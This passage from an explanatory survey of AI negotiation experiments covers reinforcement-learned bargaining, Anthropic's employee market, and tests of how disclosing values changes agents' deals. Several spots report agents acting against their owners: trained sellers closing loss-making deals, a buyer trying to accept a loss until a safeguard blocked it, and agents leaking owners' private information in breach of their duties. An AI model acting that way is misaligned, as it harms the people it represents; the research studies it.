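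The second stage, reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, undid both changes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99.0%, and its share of the surplus fell back to its starting level of about 40%.

The scoring explains much of this reversal. Good deals earned extra points, but a loss-making deal earned zero for the outcome, the same as walking away. The models therefore learned to close deals, including some bad ones. On listings where no deal could benefit both sides, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 0.25% of negotiations after the first stage and in 6.5% after the second. A penalty for losses might have changed the result, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general makes agents more agreeable.

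In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer agent first learned to open with very low offers, and its deal rate collapsed. Later in training it became aggressive again, but had apparently learned to do so without driving the seller away. The deal rate held at about 90%, and the negotiations got longer.

That lesson may not apply to other opponents. The strongest bargainer built by Lewis and colleagues, which combined reinforcement learning with planning ahead, closed 94.4% of its negotiations with the imitating agent but only 57.2% with humans. It often rephrased the same demand, which worked on the imitating agent, but humans would often rather get nothing than give in.

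When both sides train together, neither is guaranteed an opponent that concedes easily. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit against itself. The trained agents closed fewer deals than the untrained ones, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain that loss, because a fixed price would have worked for every pair. The loss looks more like a failure to coordinate on terms. The result comes from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

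Tougher training could plausibly lower deal rates, especially if both sides get it and the gains from trade are small. But o3 was the toughest of the five sellers and still closed the most deals, so lower deal rates aren't certain. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would train strong models against each other, with overlapping value ranges, until neither could do better by changing its strategy.

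### A market with real goods

In all of these experiments, researchers made up the reservation prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 where AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents listed items and haggled in a workplace chat system, without checking back with the people they represented.

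The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods. The trial shows that agents can find partners, settle on prices and make deals that people will honor, even without fixed rules for negotiating. Participants generally thought their deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The trial also showed that an agent may lack information even about what its owner wants, a problem that can't arise when researchers assign the values. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

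Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, but only one run determined the real exchange. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

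Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling or on the prices it got. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive, so the trial is weak evidence of how firms' agents would treat each other.

The trial also can't show how many good deals the agents missed. Most of the listed items went unsold, but that isn't a bargaining failure if nobody wanted them at a price the owner would accept. Sellers were asked in interviews for their minimum prices, and buyers were asked what they would pay for the things they wanted. But the interviews took place before the market opened, so buyers couldn't have given a limit for each of the 500 items.

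Comparing the parallel runs gives some evidence of missed deals. If an item sold in one run but not in another, a deal was probably possible, and the extra deals by Opus users suggest that Haiku missed some. But the buyer may have spent the money on something better in the run where the item didn't sell, and an extra deal isn't a gain if the buyer doesn't need the item, such as a second snowboard. To count the missed deals, Anthropic would have had to ask participants how much they would have paid for each unsold item and rely on their answers.

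## What happens when agents are told more: tests of information design

In most of the experiments so far, the agents bargained with whatever information they happened to have. In information design, a designer chooses what the agents learn. The simplest case is Bayesian persuasion, in which one informed sender chooses what a single receiver learns. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to announce, and the receiver knows the rule and draws the right conclusions from each announcement.

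In the territory example, a holder who thinks the challenger is equally likely to be weak or strong offers 0.2, and a strong challenger fights. An inspector who knows the challenger's strength and always reports it truthfully prevents the war. An inspector who favors the challenger can also prevent it by announcing "strong" for every strong challenger and for half of the weak ones. A third of the challengers announced as strong are then weak, which is the highest share at which the holder will still offer 0.6.

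| Inspector's rule | Chance of war | Holder's expected payoff | Challenger's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Always tell the truth | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Call half of the weak challengers strong | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of announcement prevent the average loss of 0.1 from war. The entire gain goes to the holder under the truthful rule and to the challenger under the slanted rule.

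Several obstacles make this hard to apply to AI agents. With more than one receiver, finding the best rule may take an impractical amount of computation. The receiver may not reason perfectly. The designer also needs to know what the receiver wants and what it believed beforehand. For example, if the holder initially believed that 60% of challengers were weak, then under the slanted rule it would believe that 43% of the "strong" ones were weak, so it would offer 0.2 and wars would occur again.

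Finally, the receiver has to know the sender's rule, which is difficult if the sender is an AI system that the receiver can question but not inspect. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a persuading language model explains its rule during the conversation, but the receiver still has to believe the explanation.

*Who Should Know What?* tests different disclosures on AI agents instead of calculating the best one. Ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each interacted with copies of itself in three settings. Within each setting, the researchers kept the rules and markets fixed and changed only what the agents knew about the other side. They told every agent to maximize its own gain.

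### More deals, less equal prices

In the first setting, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item for two, four or six messages, and the last message had to be an acceptance or a rejection. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own reservation price and the range that both agents' reservation prices came from. At the middle level, both also learned that a mutually beneficial price existed. At the highest level, both saw the two reservation prices.

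The researchers graded the results with a normalized Nash score. If the seller gets a share $s$ of the surplus, the score is

$$4s(1-s),$$

and a missed deal scores zero. In the machine sale, where the reservation prices are 50 and 80, a price of 65 splits the surplus equally and scores 1. A price of 77 gives the seller 90% of the surplus and scores 0.36.

Two of the models reached more deals when given exact values, but those deals were much less equal. The last column gives the split that would earn the average score.

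| Model and message limit | What both agents knew | Agreement rate | Average score of the deals | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | A beneficial price exists | 70% | 0.84 | 70–30 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Exact values | 93.3% | 0.24 | 94–6 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | A beneficial price exists | 80% | 0.89 | 67–33 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Exact values | 100% | 0.17 | 96–4 |

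With exact values, Grok 4.7 stopped missing deals, but its score, which counts missed deals as zero, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The price only divides the surplus and doesn't change its size, so the fall reflects only how the surplus was split. Total gains rose for both models when they had exact values.

The lopsided splits are roughly what theory predicts. Every message limit was even, so the agent that spoke first could also make the last offer. If it knows the other side's reservation price, it can wait until that offer and leave the other side almost none of the surplus. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they spoke first and 17.4% when the buyer did. With exact values, GPT-5.1 held out until the last possible offer in 56.7% of its six-message negotiations, up from 16.7% at the middle level. In about three-quarters of those last offers, it demanded more than it had before.

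Most models used this advantage less aggressively. With exact values, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored 0.24 when it had two messages and 0.92 when it had six. With six messages, exact values raised the overall score for seven of the ten models.

The effect of exact values also depended on the size of the surplus. The researchers paired four models with one another in six-message negotiations. When the surplus was 15 or less, exact values raised every pair's score, by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100. When it was above 35, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 lost 13.3 to 28.4 points, and the other three gained 1.7 to 8.8.

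A likely reason is that agents can miss a narrow range of acceptable prices if they have to guess where it is. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. Both knew that a mutually beneficial price existed, but the seller opened at 70 and was still asking for 55 in its last offer. The buyer tried to accept, although it had recognized in its reasoning that it would take a loss, and a safeguard blocked the deal. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making deals in 8.9% of negotiations at the lowest level of disclosure, 5.6% at the middle level and none when exact values were disclosed.

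When the surplus is large, agents have less trouble finding an acceptable price, so the score depends more on how they divide the gains. But each size group contained only five pairs of reservation prices, so the exact figures could easily change with different pairs.

### Why bidders who know every value still miss trades

Disclosing exact values also reduced total gains in the second setting, a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. All six submitted a price at the same time and couldn't revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low. Here, at the middle level of disclosure, agents saw how the buyers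 ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but no numbers.

| Model | Share of possible gains realized with rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Gains fell for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and if every profitable pair had traded, each model would have realized more than 99% of the gains. But once they saw the exact values, sellers asked for more with every model, and buyers bid less with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. As a result, many bids no longer reached the asking prices.

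Agents can miss a trade even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a buyer with a value of 80 and a seller with a cost of 50 each know both numbers. If the buyer is going to bid 70, the seller's best response is to ask exactly 70, because asking less lowers the midpoint and asking more loses the sale. The buyer also wants to bid what the seller asks. Any price from 50 to 80 can therefore be an equilibrium, and knowing the values doesn't tell either side which price the other has in mind. If the seller asks 70 and the buyer bids 60, they both get nothing, and this auction doesn't let them try again as they could in a conversation.

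Agents that know only their own value and a ranking can't tell how much they can demand, which is presumably why they stay closer to their reservation prices. The auction results fit this explanation, because losses were largest where even the last worthwhile trade had a wide margin, which leaves more room for incompatible demands. So full disclosure removed the private information but left a coordination problem, like the one that can prevent a deal between two agents even when they can perfectly prove what they know and commit to what they promise.

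All six pairings of different models realized a smaller share of the possible gains with exact values, with drops of 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. This includes the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with exact values when it bargained against itself.

### Trading goods without money

In the third setting, two agents traded goods without money, so the terms of the deal affected the total gains as well as how they were split. In one market, agent A has four spare units of good X and agent B has four spare units of good Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap all four units, A gains 40 and B gains 360, for a total of 400. If A instead gives one X for all four Y, A gains 175 and B gains 75, for a total of 250.

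An agent can see that B would still gain from the second swap if it knows B's exact values, but not if it knows only that B prefers X. No other swap would be better for both agents, so the second swap isn't strictly a bargaining failure. B would pay A to accept the first swap, but it has no money.

When agents were told exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's realized gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. In markets that gave the second agent more room for one-sided swaps, GPT-6 Sol made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised its own gain but reduced the total. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points, and the first lost 22.5.

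With exact values, Claude Sonnet 5's realized gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both agents were better off. Exact values mostly helped GPT-6 Sol take a larger share, possibly because it already found nearly all the gains from rankings alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good swaps, and exact values may have helped it find them.

Results from more complicated trades support this explanation. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, the agents had to work out which goods were worth exchanging. Exact values led to better proposals from all ten models and higher realized gains for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's gains barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values when there were two goods, increased its realized gains from 63.8% to 80.4%.

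### Telling a mediator instead

Exact values can help a mediator find a good swap without giving the negotiating agents a chance to exploit those values. To test this, the researchers added a third copy of the same model as a mediator and instructed it to maximize total gains. The mediator proposed a swap, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gains in the four models tested. When the agents negotiated directly in the same 30 markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values.

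When the mediator had only rankings or less, direct negotiation produced higher gains than mediation, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the information, since the mediator also had a different goal and followed different rules.

A real mediator would have to get its information from the parties, though it may not need all of it at once. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes mediators that ask a series of questions and search for a jointly beneficial deal as the answers come in. But *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that if a mediator learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to change a proposal, no algorithm can always find the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Asking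 for less information also doesn't remove the parties' incentive to misreport.

### When only one side is told

Telling just one agent the exact values mainly tests who gets the surplus. In the single-item negotiations with two messages, telling only the seller these values raised its gain for all ten models when it made the offer, compared with telling both sides that a beneficial price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the seller could only accept or reject it and so had little use for the buyer's reservation price. Its gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models.

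Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a supplier increasing amounts of information about a purchaser. The two had ten rounds to settle on a price, and the supplier always spoke first. In one set of negotiations, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit was 120. In the other, the numbers were 70 and 150, so the surplus was 80 in both. The supplier knew one of four things:

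- only its own cost;
- a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry;
- for certain, that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier;
- all of that, plus the purchaser's exact limit.

The supplier's share of the surplus was highest when it was told the purchaser's exact limit, at 0.56 in the first set and 0.68 in the second, which correspond to prices of about 85 and 124. Even then, the purchaser kept a good part of the surplus.

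The effect on agreement was less consistent. In the second set, almost no negotiations succeeded when the supplier knew that the purchaser had no alternative but didn't know its limit. The basic trade-off could explain this, since the supplier had a reason to be tough but couldn't tell when it was asking too much. But agreement didn't collapse in the first set, where the supplier had the same information and the surplus was equally large. The collapse is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs, and Huang and colleagues don't match their run-by-run agreement data to the conditions.

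Other experiments also suggest that agents make poor use of an information advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what their counterparts cared about. The agents understood this early and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for what they valued most in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. The informed agents in the grocery experiment had the same weakness. An agent without this weakness would probably take a larger share, so these results may understate how much one-sided information would help it.

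### Who would supply the true values?

In the disclosure experiments, the researchers supplied the information, and it was always true. The "verifier" that confirmed a beneficial price was just a line in the agents' instructions. These experiments test how agents use true information, but not whether they would reveal it. Outside the laboratory, a designer would need something like voluntary or conditional disclosure to obtain that information.

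An agent acting for its owner often has good reason to withhold private information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) compared negotiations against a programmed counterpart with and without one added sentence that disclosed an agent's private information. When both versions ended in a deal, disclosure lowered the agent's normalized surplus (its gain, rescaled so that scenarios can be compared) by 0.30 to 0.32. It also lowered the deal rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. The size of these effects depends on how the researchers programmed the counterpart to respond.

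Yet in up to 42% of the ordinary negotiations, the agents had already disclosed the information without the added sentence. A designer can't count on that lasting, because owners will want to stop it, though doing so may not be easy. For one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra instructions reduced breaches of the agent's duties to its owner, but the deal rate dropped from 59% to 26%.
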